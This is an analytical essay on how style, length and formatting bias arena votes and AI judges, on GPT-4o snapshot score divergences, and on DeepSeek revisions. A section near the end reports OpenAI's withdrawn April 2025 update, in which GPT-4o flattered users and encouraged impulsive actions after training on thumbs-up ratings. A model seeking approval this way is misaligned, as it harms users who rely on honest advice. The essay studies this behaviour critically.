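The method works because no model's answers are always longer than its opponent's. As an invented example, suppose voters choose model A over model B 66% of the time when A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 54% of the time when it is one standard deviation shorter. These shares imply a γ of 0.25 for length, and a 60% share for A when the answers are equally long, which is a lead of 72 points. If A writes the longer answer in three-quarters of the battles, it will win 63% of them, and its ordinary lead will be 93 points,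 of which style control removes 21.

LMSYS published these coefficients for the real votes:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

With all four features in the regression, one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points, which would give a model 56% of the vote against an otherwise equal opponent. The same amount of extra formatting adds 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. The conversion assumes that the coefficients apply to standardized differences, and *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method on its own votes, describes them that way. The size of a standard deviation depends on how much the lengths varied. If it were 0.3, an answer twice as long as the other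 would gain about 48 points.

The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out, because longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. The formatting coefficients then include part of the effect of length. Similarly, the length coefficient could include the effect of anything else that tends to come with a longer answer, such as a fuller explanation.

Judging by the style-controlled scores, length and formatting account for about 29 points, or two-fifths, of the April 2024 snapshot's 70-point lead over the original GPT-4. An average length advantage of two-thirds of a standard deviation would be enough to produce those 29 points.

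### What happened to OpenAI's rankings

LMSYS reported how the adjustment changed the ranks of the leading models in August 2024. These are the results for OpenAI's models. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
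| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 17 | 14 | 12 | 13 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, fell the furthest under style control. It had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people considered much stronger, but it dropped to 11th while Claude rose to fourth. On hard prompts, it fell from fourth to 11th. Adjusting for formatting alone put it 11th overall, while adjusting for length alone put it only eighth, so the formatting of its answers probably helped it more than their length did. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller network than GPT-4o, so its fall is weak evidence about revisions of a shared base.

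The other models in the table held their place or rose. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first, and the original GPT-4o of May 2024 climbed from fifth to second. Longer answers and heavier formatting therefore can't be the main reason those two ranked so high.

All three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots also rose in rank, even though the April snapshot's lead over the original GPT-4 shrank. The ranks compare GPT-4 Turbo with its rivals in August 2024, and style accounted for more of several rivals' scores than of its own. Grok-2-mini, for example, fell from sixth to 18th. The 70-point lead is over the original GPT-4, a March 2023 model that was not among the 20 LMSYS listed. A snapshot can therefore lose part of its lead over its predecessor and still overtake its current rivals. Likewise, chatgpt-4o-latest may have lost points even though it stayed in first place.

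Scores may also understate how clearly voters prefer one version of a model to another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted, compared with 1.12 times for different models from the same company. The proposed explanation is that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If the 1.37 factor applies to the gap in points, a later version with a 70-point lead would get over 63% of the vote against the earlier one, instead of 60%. The effect was related to how similar the two models' answers were in wording and format. When two versions give much the same content, differences in presentation may therefore decide more of the votes.

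### Tone, emoji and the current leaderboard

By 2025, newer models were writing more cheerfully and using more emoji. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April of that year, extended style control to cover both by adding tone and emoji count to the regression. The researchers counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

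| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

Emoji made almost no difference, and tone mattered far less than length. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, much larger than the regression coefficients imply. This is probably because very positive answers also tended to be longer or to come from better models, which only the regression adjusts for.

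Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for an insult, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred the models that gave one.

One of LMArena's examples shows how hard it is to separate tone from quality. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each of them has two sisters. The answer, which LMArena gives as an example of a negative tone, opens with a remark that there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl and concludes that she has seven sisters. She has one, so a voter may have rejected this answer because it was wrong, regardless of its tone.

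With the full set of controls, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. This supports the suspicion that presentation accounted for part of the experimental Maverick's 125-point advantage over the public version, but a change in rank doesn't show how much.

According to *RSI Arena*, the main text leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. Scores copied from the site before then are usually unadjusted, so comparing them with later ones can make a model seem to have changed when only the scoring method did. LMArena has since released its leaderboard code, which includes an example of the style-controlled version.

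Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators went back to the ordinary score as the default for models that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. They have also used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, they began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. Voters in those battles favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat, so the operators added a term to the regression for each bias.

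### Tests where the quality of the answers is known

Arena votes alone can't show whether voters were right to prefer a longer answer. For that, researchers need answers whose quality they already know.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had AI models write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This suggests that a model can gain more votes by writing fluently and at length than by getting its facts right. It doesn't show that people prefer a wrong answer to an equally well-written correct one, because the experiment compared one kind of flaw with another.

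Wu and Aji then collected separate ratings for different qualities, including accuracy, instead of one overall verdict. This significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The crowd workers probably often missed the errors, because if they had noticed them but cared more about style, the separate ratings should have shown it.

An answer's length can affect whether people notice its mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether an AI model's answers were correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Arena's adjustment can't represent a pattern like this because it has a single coefficient for length, which treats added length as always pushing votes in the same direction.

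*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality. In its original data, the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and human raters chose it 66.9% of the time. In the comparisons where the outputs were closest in length, differing by at most 337 words, raters chose it 64.0% of the time. The drop might have been larger if length had been driving the choices.

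The researchers also generated new, longer outputs to reverse the difference in length, and asked the original raters to judge again. Under a simple model, the preference for the better output is Q + L before the reversal and Q − L after it, where L is the effect of length and Q is everything else. The average of the two is Q. But this works only if the new output gains nothing except length. A longer answer usually explains more or covers more points, in which case L includes some real quality. *JudgmentBench* concedes that the calculation can't separate a bias toward length from a preference for better content.

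### AI judges

Developers often use AI models as judges because AI judges are cheaper and faster than human ones. Some developers also train new releases on these judges' preferences, so a bias in the judge can end up in the release.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of AI judges with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests. The preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and the judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. This is a stronger result than a general preference for long answers, because a release could win many more comparisons without improving in any of these areas. However, the result concerns AI judges, and arena voters may be better at spotting substance.

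The same study found that supervised fine-tuning had a large effect on the measures that the judges' preferences did not track. More training data and more varied prompts produced the largest gains. Post-training can thus improve substance considerably, but an AI judge's preferences may be a poor way to detect that improvement.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a more recent study, examined how AI judges ranked answers to medical questions. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on one set of questions, and up to 3.00 places better in longer conversations. These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and they account for which model wrote each answer. The judges also scored the longer answers higher on a rubric, by 0.59 points on the first set. The bias may have affected the rubric scores too, or the longer answers may have covered more of what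 the rubric required.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) makes the second explanation harder to accept for medical advice in general. The preferred answers in its clinical comparisons were systematically longer, but models that won more comparisons tended to do worse on the parts of the rubric that mattered most for safety. This held for both short and long case descriptions.

### Other analyses of people's votes

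Scale AI runs its own arena, where people compare answers in the middle of their ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, so part of the difference may reflect which models write long answers. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

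Liu (2026) tried to predict the winner of about 98,000 arena battles using only 11 features of the text, such as word count, paragraphs and bold passages. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, this style-only model rates the winner higher 65.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Word count was the best predictor by a wide margin. A measure of flattery had no significant effect.

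Liu reports a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.044 and concludes that style leaves about 96% of the variation in preferences unexplained. That reading overstates the role of substance, because votes are noisy and even very good predictions score low on this measure. If every battle had true odds of 60 to 40, someone who knew which side was favored each time would score only 0.029.

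Liu goes too far in the other direction when he calls the top of the leaderboard a beauty pageant. He looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, and found that style predicted the winner with a score of 58.5%, compared with 53% for the models' identities. But identity was bound to predict little between models chosen for being about equally strong, and 58.5% isn't far above chance either. One of two equally strong models can also give a better answer to a particular prompt, and that answer may well be longer or better organized.

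Liu found that the coefficient for word count was 0.14 in close battles and 0.58 elsewhere, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more in the close ones. Much of the apparent advantage of long answers thus came from strong models writing more than weak ones. LMSYS avoids most of this problem by giving each model its own strength. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in the French arena Compar:IA, points out that the coefficients for features then account for stable differences between models. Successive releases of one model are usually fairly close in strength, so Liu's result suggests that layout may matter more between them, and length less, than the overall figures imply.

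### What the adjustment may wrongly remove or leave in

Style control relies on ordinary arena votes rather than an experiment that changes only the style. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation and gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. If 25 of the 43 points for extra length were actually due to better reasoning, style control would still remove all 43.

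This problem is especially awkward for revisions of a shared base, because the same training often changes both length and accuracy. After the June 2023 update, for example, GPT-4 mostly stopped writing out its working on the prime-number questions. Treating that change as purely stylistic would miss its most important aspect, the connection to accuracy.

Scale AI compares the same Claude models with and without extended thinking, so the network and its training are identical and only the computation per answer differs. Before any adjustments, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 were tied for second place, and those of Claude Opus 4 were tied for sixth. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and also loading time, since its users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. It suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. After all the adjustments, the thinking versions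 of the Claude models scored 26 to 42 points lower than the ordinary ones.

Adjusting for loading time makes sense if voters were responding only to the wait. But thinking takes time, and the thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, so the adjustment could also subtract some of the benefit of thinking. The lower scores are therefore only weak evidence that thinking made the answers worse.

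The adjustment can also remove too little. It includes no term for clear wording, a confident manner or well-chosen examples, so their effects stay in the model's score. *What Wins a Vote?* measured vocabulary along with length and formatting, and still warns that what remains "should not be read as pure skill". The 41 points that GPT-4 keeps after style control could therefore be more or less than its actual gain in substance.

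It is also unclear what the adjusted score means. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as estimating what people would prefer if every model had the same style. But a terse model that had to write twice as much would have to add something, which might be useful detail or padding. The regression can't show which, because the data don't include that longer answer.

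A single set of coefficients also treats all users and prompts alike. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated separate rankings for 115 active arena users and found an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most individuals' preferences. But these users asked an average of 59 different questions, and the study covered 20 models, so each personal score rested on about six battles. By the usual formula, the standard error of such a score would be roughly 140 points. Chance alone could therefore produce most of the disagreement. The correlation also depends on the rating method, since the same votes gave an average of 0.43 with the Elo system.

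### Whether style is part of quality

Some people object that adjusting the score for style makes it less meaningful, because a clear and pleasant answer is better than a confusing one with the same content. LMSYS partly accepted this when it introduced the adjustment, writing that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." The site therefore let visitors see the ranking with and without the adjustment.

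Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, takes this view further and treats style as something users value in its own right. From arena votes, he estimated that the average user's benefit from the available models rose by 38 to 54% in the year to July 2025, depending on whether people stick with one company's models or choose the best one for each question. Improvements in intelligence accounted for 61% of the rise, and the rest came from tone, readability, formatting and similar qualities. Intelligence accounted for more of the gain in coding, at 71%, while style accounted for 44 to 47% of the gain in practical guidance.

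The estimates come from a preliminary draft, and the split between style and intelligence depends on how Caoui measures intelligence. He uses benchmark scores, whether a model reasons before answering, and how much text it can take in. If a model improved at something useful that these measures miss, such as understanding a vague request, the gain could be counted as style.

He also found that good style depends on the task. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical advice. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical advice. Adapting style to the task is arguably a skill, and style control gives a model little credit for it.

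Users sometimes care enough about style to choose a less capable model. After OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back GPT-4o because so many people still preferred the older model's manner. It seems wrong to treat that preference as a measurement error.

The defense is more convincing when readers can judge the result for themselves. Someone planning a trip can tell whether a list is easier to use than a long paragraph. But a patient reading medical advice may be unable to tell that the answer that looks more thorough is less safe, and a preference based on that mistake is not evidence of quality.

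It also matters how easily a user or developer could change the style. OpenAI's o3 often wrote plain text without Markdown when people used it through Scale AI's platform, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it from ninth place to fifth. A line in the prompt asking for headings and lists might have raised its rank by a similar amount. The plain text was a drawback for someone choosing a product as it comes, but it is almost no evidence of what o3 could do.

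## GPT-4o's snapshots, where ratings and exam scores diverged

OpenAI revised GPT-4o repeatedly in the year after its release in May 2024, and for two of the revisions, ratings diverged from other measures of quality. The November 2024 version ranked first in the arena but scored lower on several exams. Users in trials liked the April 2025 version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

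### Dated snapshots and chatgpt-4o-latest

The dated GPT-4o names available to developers (gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20) each refer to a fixed snapshot. The name chatgpt-4o-latest instead gave developers whatever version ChatGPT was using at the time. In August 2024, chatgpt-4o-latest ranked first in the arena, while that month's dated snapshot ranked seventh.

In November 2024, OpenAI released a single model under both names, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024). In 2025, the two names again referred to different models. *GPT-4o (Nov '24)*, a page from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists a March 2025 version of chatgpt-4o-latest as the newer release. The April 2025 update also went to ChatGPT.

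These versions very probably share a base. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and that each one "involves new post-training". The November version also kept the October 2023 knowledge cutoff. But OpenAI didn't say it left the base unchanged, and the "fresher data" it lists among the changes prepared for April 2025 could mean further pretraining.

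OpenAI published scores for the three dated snapshots in *simple-evals*, its public code for running common tests. GPT-4o mini, a smaller network, is included here for comparison.

| Test | May | August | November | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 40.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.7 | 82.0 |
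| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 83.7 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 39.0 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 9.5 |

From May to August, some scores rose by a few points and others fell by a few. From August to November, the GPQA and MATH scores fell by more than 7 points each and the MMLU score fell by 3, while scores on the other four tests hardly changed.

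The August and November snapshots may have been tested on different MATH problems. OpenAI notes that it tests models "on or after o1" on MATH-500, a newer set of problems drawn in the same way as the original, and the November snapshot came out between the preview of o1 and the full version. Different problems would add noise, but probably not enough to explain the 7.4-point fall. Even if each snapshot had been tested on a different set of only 500 problems, the fall would be about 2.6 standard errors.

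### First in the arena in November 2024

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested the November version in the arena for a week before its release, under the name "anonymous-chatbot". It received about 8,000 votes and scored 1361, ahead of an experimental Gemini model that Google had released a week earlier. With that many votes, the standard error is about 4 points.

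OpenAI had advertised more natural and engaging writing, and voters seem to have agreed. The creative-writing score rose from 1365 to 1402, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the previous version. Only some of the 8,000 votes could have been about creative writing, but even if just 1,000 were, the gain would be a little over three standard errors. GPT-4o also rose from second to first in coding and on hard prompts, and from fourth to third in mathematics.

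It also ranked first with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, so those can't be the main reason it won. Style control doesn't adjust for the quality of the prose, but there is little reason to do that in creative writing, where the prose is what the user asked for.

However, the ratings and the exam scores compare the November version with different earlier models. Neowin reports that it rose from second place. The August snapshot had ranked seventh when it came out, so the version in second place was presumably the previous chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis compared the November version's exam scores with those of the August snapshot, which OpenAI had made for developers. ChatGPT's own version may already have been weaker on these exams before November, in which case the November update lowered its scores by less than this comparison suggests. OpenAI's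 table has no row for chatgpt-4o-latest that could settle this.

GPT-4 Turbo had shown the opposite pattern earlier in the year. Between its January and April 2024 snapshots, which may well share a base model, the scores OpenAI recorded rose from 41.4 to 49.3 on GPQA and from 64.5 to 73.4 on MATH. The arena score rose by only 12 points, so voters barely noticed a revision that gained about as much on these exams as the November GPT-4o lost. Most arena users presumably don't ask questions at the limit of what either version can do.

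### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis tested the November version within a day of its release and posted the results on X. Digital Trends reported them in *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024). GPT-4o's score on Artificial Analysis's overall quality index fell from 77 to 71, the same as GPT-4o mini's. The company advised developers not to switch from the August snapshot without careful testing.

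Epoch AI found much less of a decline. Its current results are in Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. Here are all three sets of scores on the two tests that they have more or less in common:

| Test and evaluator | August | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Artificial Analysis | 51 | 39 | −12 |
| GPQA, OpenAI | 53.1 | 46.0 | −7.1 |
| GPQA, Epoch AI | 49 | 48 | −1 |
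| MATH, Artificial Analysis | 78 | 69 | −9 |
| MATH, OpenAI | 75.9 | 68.5 | −7.4 |
| MATH, hardest problems only, Epoch AI | 53 | 50 | −3 |

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, so the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are random variation in the model's answers, differences in how the evaluators ran the test, and differences in the model OpenAI was serving at the time.

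Random variation is unlikely to explain why Artificial Analysis measured a fall of 12 points on GPQA Diamond and Epoch AI a fall of 1 point. An older Epoch AI table gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for GPT-4o on this test, apparently from one run to the next. If an evaluator ran each snapshot once, the difference between two snapshots would have a standard error of 2.5 × √2, or 3.5 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test and averages the results, which divides the error by four, to 0.9 points. The two falls are therefore about three standard errors apart even if Artificial Analysis ran each snapshot only once, and it probably ran them more often, since it described its lower scores as consistent. OpenAI's fall of 7.1 points is only 1.7 standard errors from Epoch AI's if OpenAI ran each snapshot once, so those two results could differ by chance.

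The settings differed. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty and uses the default temperature, which was 1.0 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's code uses a temperature of 0.5 and starts with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The prompts are otherwise nearly identical, and both ask the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. Artificial Analysis' settings from November 2024 are harder to establish because its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a newer index with different tests.

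Small differences in settings could matter a good deal here. Epoch AI says prompts had more effect on older models, and GPT-4o is one of those. When it tried several prompts and temperatures on a recent reasoning model, GPQA scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

Another possible cause of the lower score is the program that reads the answers. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and a few weak models have scored below the guessing rate of 25% for that reason. OpenAI notes that it adjusted the pattern that finds the answer for its GPQA scores. If the November version could answer 48% of the questions correctly but put 19% of its answers, right and wrong alike, in a form that Artificial Analysis' program couldn't read, it would score 39%. GPT-4 lost most of its programming score in much the same way in June 2023, when it began to wrap its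 code in formatting marks. There is no direct evidence that this happened to GPT-4o, but new post-training for more natural writing might change how a model ends its answers.

Artificial Analysis may also have tested the model before it was running properly. Epoch AI found that companies serving open-weight models tend to have more errors with new models than with established ones, and that these errors can lower scores substantially. OpenAI serves its own models and may have fewer of these errors, but the risk is a reason to prefer tests run a few weeks after a release.

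Epoch AI's mathematics scores for the same models have changed over time. On the hardest MATH problems, the May snapshot scored 48% in the older table and now scores 51%, while the August snapshot rose from 47% to 53%. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained several points. The snapshots are supposed to be fixed, so Epoch AI probably changed how it runs or grades the test. The August snapshot went from 1 point behind the May snapshot to 2 points ahead, a 3-point shift that is as large as the fall from August to November. GPT-4o mini also scored 48% in the older table, the same as the May snapshot, so this test was not good at distinguishing a large model from a small one.

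### What the flat index can show

Epoch AI's capabilities index also looks flat, with current scores of 128 for the May version, 127 for August and 129 for November. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* has the same figure for May. Taken at face value, these scores make the November version the best of the three.

That is weak evidence against a decline. Epoch AI listed the scores with their intervals in an earlier copy of the index:

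| Model | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 125.9 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | 126.5 to 133.1 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | 122.2 to 129.9 |

The August version scored slightly higher than the May one in this copy and scores slightly lower now. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds benchmarks, so differences of a point or two appear and disappear without any change in the models.

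The index puts GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only 2 points apart, with overlapping intervals, so it can't rule out Artificial Analysis's earlier claim that the November version was no better than mini. The snapshots also took partly different tests. Epoch AI lists a video test and SimpleBench for the August version, but a forecasting test, a cybersecurity test and WeirdML for the November one. The index is designed to handle such gaps, but results from tests that only one snapshot took can easily hide a fall on GPQA and MATH.

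### A trade-off, a smaller model or noise

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores. OpenAI recorded falls on three tests, and it had no reason to understate its new model's performance. The 3-point fall on MMLU is the strongest statistical evidence, because that test has about 14,000 questions. Even on a random tenth of them, the fall would be about 2.4 standard errors. Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o* adds that benchmark questions spread across the internet over time, which tends to push scores up, so a fall is more surprising than a rise. That argument is weaker here because the model's training data still ended in October 2023.

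Artificial Analysis concluded that the November version was probably a smaller model. Apart from the test scores, its main evidence was that speed had risen from about 80 to about 180 tokens per second. It acknowledged that OpenAI's models are often faster on launch day, before many people use them, but it had never seen a twofold difference. It also noted that OpenAI had not cut the price. OpenAI could have switched to a cheaper model without passing on the savings, so the unchanged price is weak evidence for or against a smaller model.

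Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, are the best evidence that the November version was not a much smaller network. Small networks store fewer rare facts, and OpenAI's small models, from GPT-4o mini to o4-mini, all score between 7.6 and 20.2. The November version scored 38.8, almost the same as the May and August versions. In OpenAI's tests, it was also well ahead of GPT-4o mini on GPQA and MMLU, and fell behind it only on MATH. Two models can get the same score on an index that averages several tests even when they are good at different things.

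A version of the same network with its weights stored at lower precision is harder to rule out, because it would explain the speed and OpenAI's scores about as well as a change in training does. But nobody has shown that OpenAI compressed the model this way, and Epoch AI's nearly unchanged GPQA score is evidence that any compression did not seriously damage it.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI trained the model to write better, which made it worse at exam questions. OpenAI said that it aimed to improve writing, voters noticed the improvement, and OpenAI generally describes its updates as new post-training. Scores fell most on tests where a model usually benefits from careful working. If the new training encouraged the model to reach its answer sooner, it would make more mistakes on those tests and about as many as before on short factual questions. The June 2023 update to GPT-4 seems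 to have had this effect on problems about prime and happy numbers.

The arena results count slightly against this explanation, since GPT-4o also moved up in mathematics, coding and hard prompts. But voters may reward a clearly explained answer without checking whether it is correct. The idea is fairly easy to test because Epoch AI publishes its transcripts for GPQA Diamond, so someone could compare how much the August and November versions write before they answer. If the November version writes less, they could then ask it for full working and see whether its score recovers.

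Even if there was a trade-off, the base model did not make it necessary. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, probably started from GPT-4o's base with some continued pretraining. It scored 66.3 on GPQA, 20 points more than the November GPT-4o, and 41.6 on SimpleQA, only 3 points more. When OpenAI aimed for a model that suited developers, it could evidently get much better scientific reasoning from roughly the same network.

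The November update probably made GPT-4o somewhat worse at exam questions, and post-training is the most likely cause. The size of the loss is uncertain and seems to depend on the test settings. The estimate of a 12-point fall on GPQA is probably too high, since OpenAI found a fall of 7 points and Epoch AI found 1.

### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing another update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model praised users too readily, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

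This behavior is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes it as seeking human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate a model's answers instead of improving the answers.

OpenAI explained the cause in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, it grades each answer using several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI combines the signals with different weights, and the weights shape how the model behaves.

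For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also prepared changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory may have made the problem worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

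A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to signals that behave like users' ratings, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

With w = 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If two separate changes each add 0.2, each passes when tested alone, but together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers score equally when w is one-third. Above that, reinforcement learning repeatedly pushes the model toward flattery, so a slight difference in reward can produce a large change in behavior.

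Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those results looked good too. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results and released the model.

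The offline tests missed the problem because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the approval process. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, but here the model was harming ordinary users.

The A/B test had a more basic weakness. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get more approval will get more approval in the test, whether or not its answers are better. The test could therefore show that the training had raised approval, but not that it had improved the answers.

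Timing probably made this worse. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may press thumbs-up that afternoon and regret the plan months later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

Arena votes might not have revealed the problem either. Liu found that flattery had no significant effect on those votes, but arena visitors are often trying out two unknown models on a test question. ChatGPT users, as OpenAI noted, increasingly ask for deeply personal advice, and those conversations give a model more opportunities to flatter them.

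The April update is a clear case in which users preferred a revision in a trial and its developer then judged it to be worse. OpenAI has not published how large the preference was in the A/B test or how much more sycophantic the model became, and it called its analysis of the causes an early assessment. But its account is believable because it reflects badly on the company. The quick change to the system prompt removed much of the harm without retraining, which suggests that the model could still give balanced answers and that the update had mainly changed which answers it gave by default.

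OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to its expert testers' impressions. Those impressions may be the hardest to act on, because testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has not said how often this happens. Stopping every release that felt slightly off would prevent some mistakes like this one but also block some real improvements.

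## Open-weight revisions, where the shared base can be checked

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagreed about GPT-4o's November update partly because neither could be sure what OpenAI was serving on the day of the test. Published weights remove that doubt. A tester can download both versions, run them in one harness with the same settings, and repeat the test years later, which is impossible with the GPT-4 snapshots of 2023 because OpenAI has shut them down. If the developer also publishes the base model, outsiders can test it and compare weights to confirm that both releases came from it.

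The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best series of open-weight revisions. It released both the base model and the finished assistant for V3, and did the same for V4 in 2026. 4o4 AI notes that this is rare for models of this size. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU hours to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it had good reason to reuse the base.

### Four revisions, and what DeepSeek said about each

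The table lists four DeepSeek revisions, with DeepSeek's scores on a programming test before and after each one. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and DeepSWE tests agents on software engineering.

| Revision | What DeepSeek says about the change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to V3-0324 (March 2025) | Same base | LiveCodeBench | 39.2 | 49.2 |
| R1 to R1-0528 (May 2025) | Same base, only post-training changed | LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 73.3 |
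| V4-Flash preview to 0731 (July 2026) | Same architecture, gains entirely from post-training | DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 |
| V4-Pro preview to 0813 (August 2026) | Same model structure | DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 |

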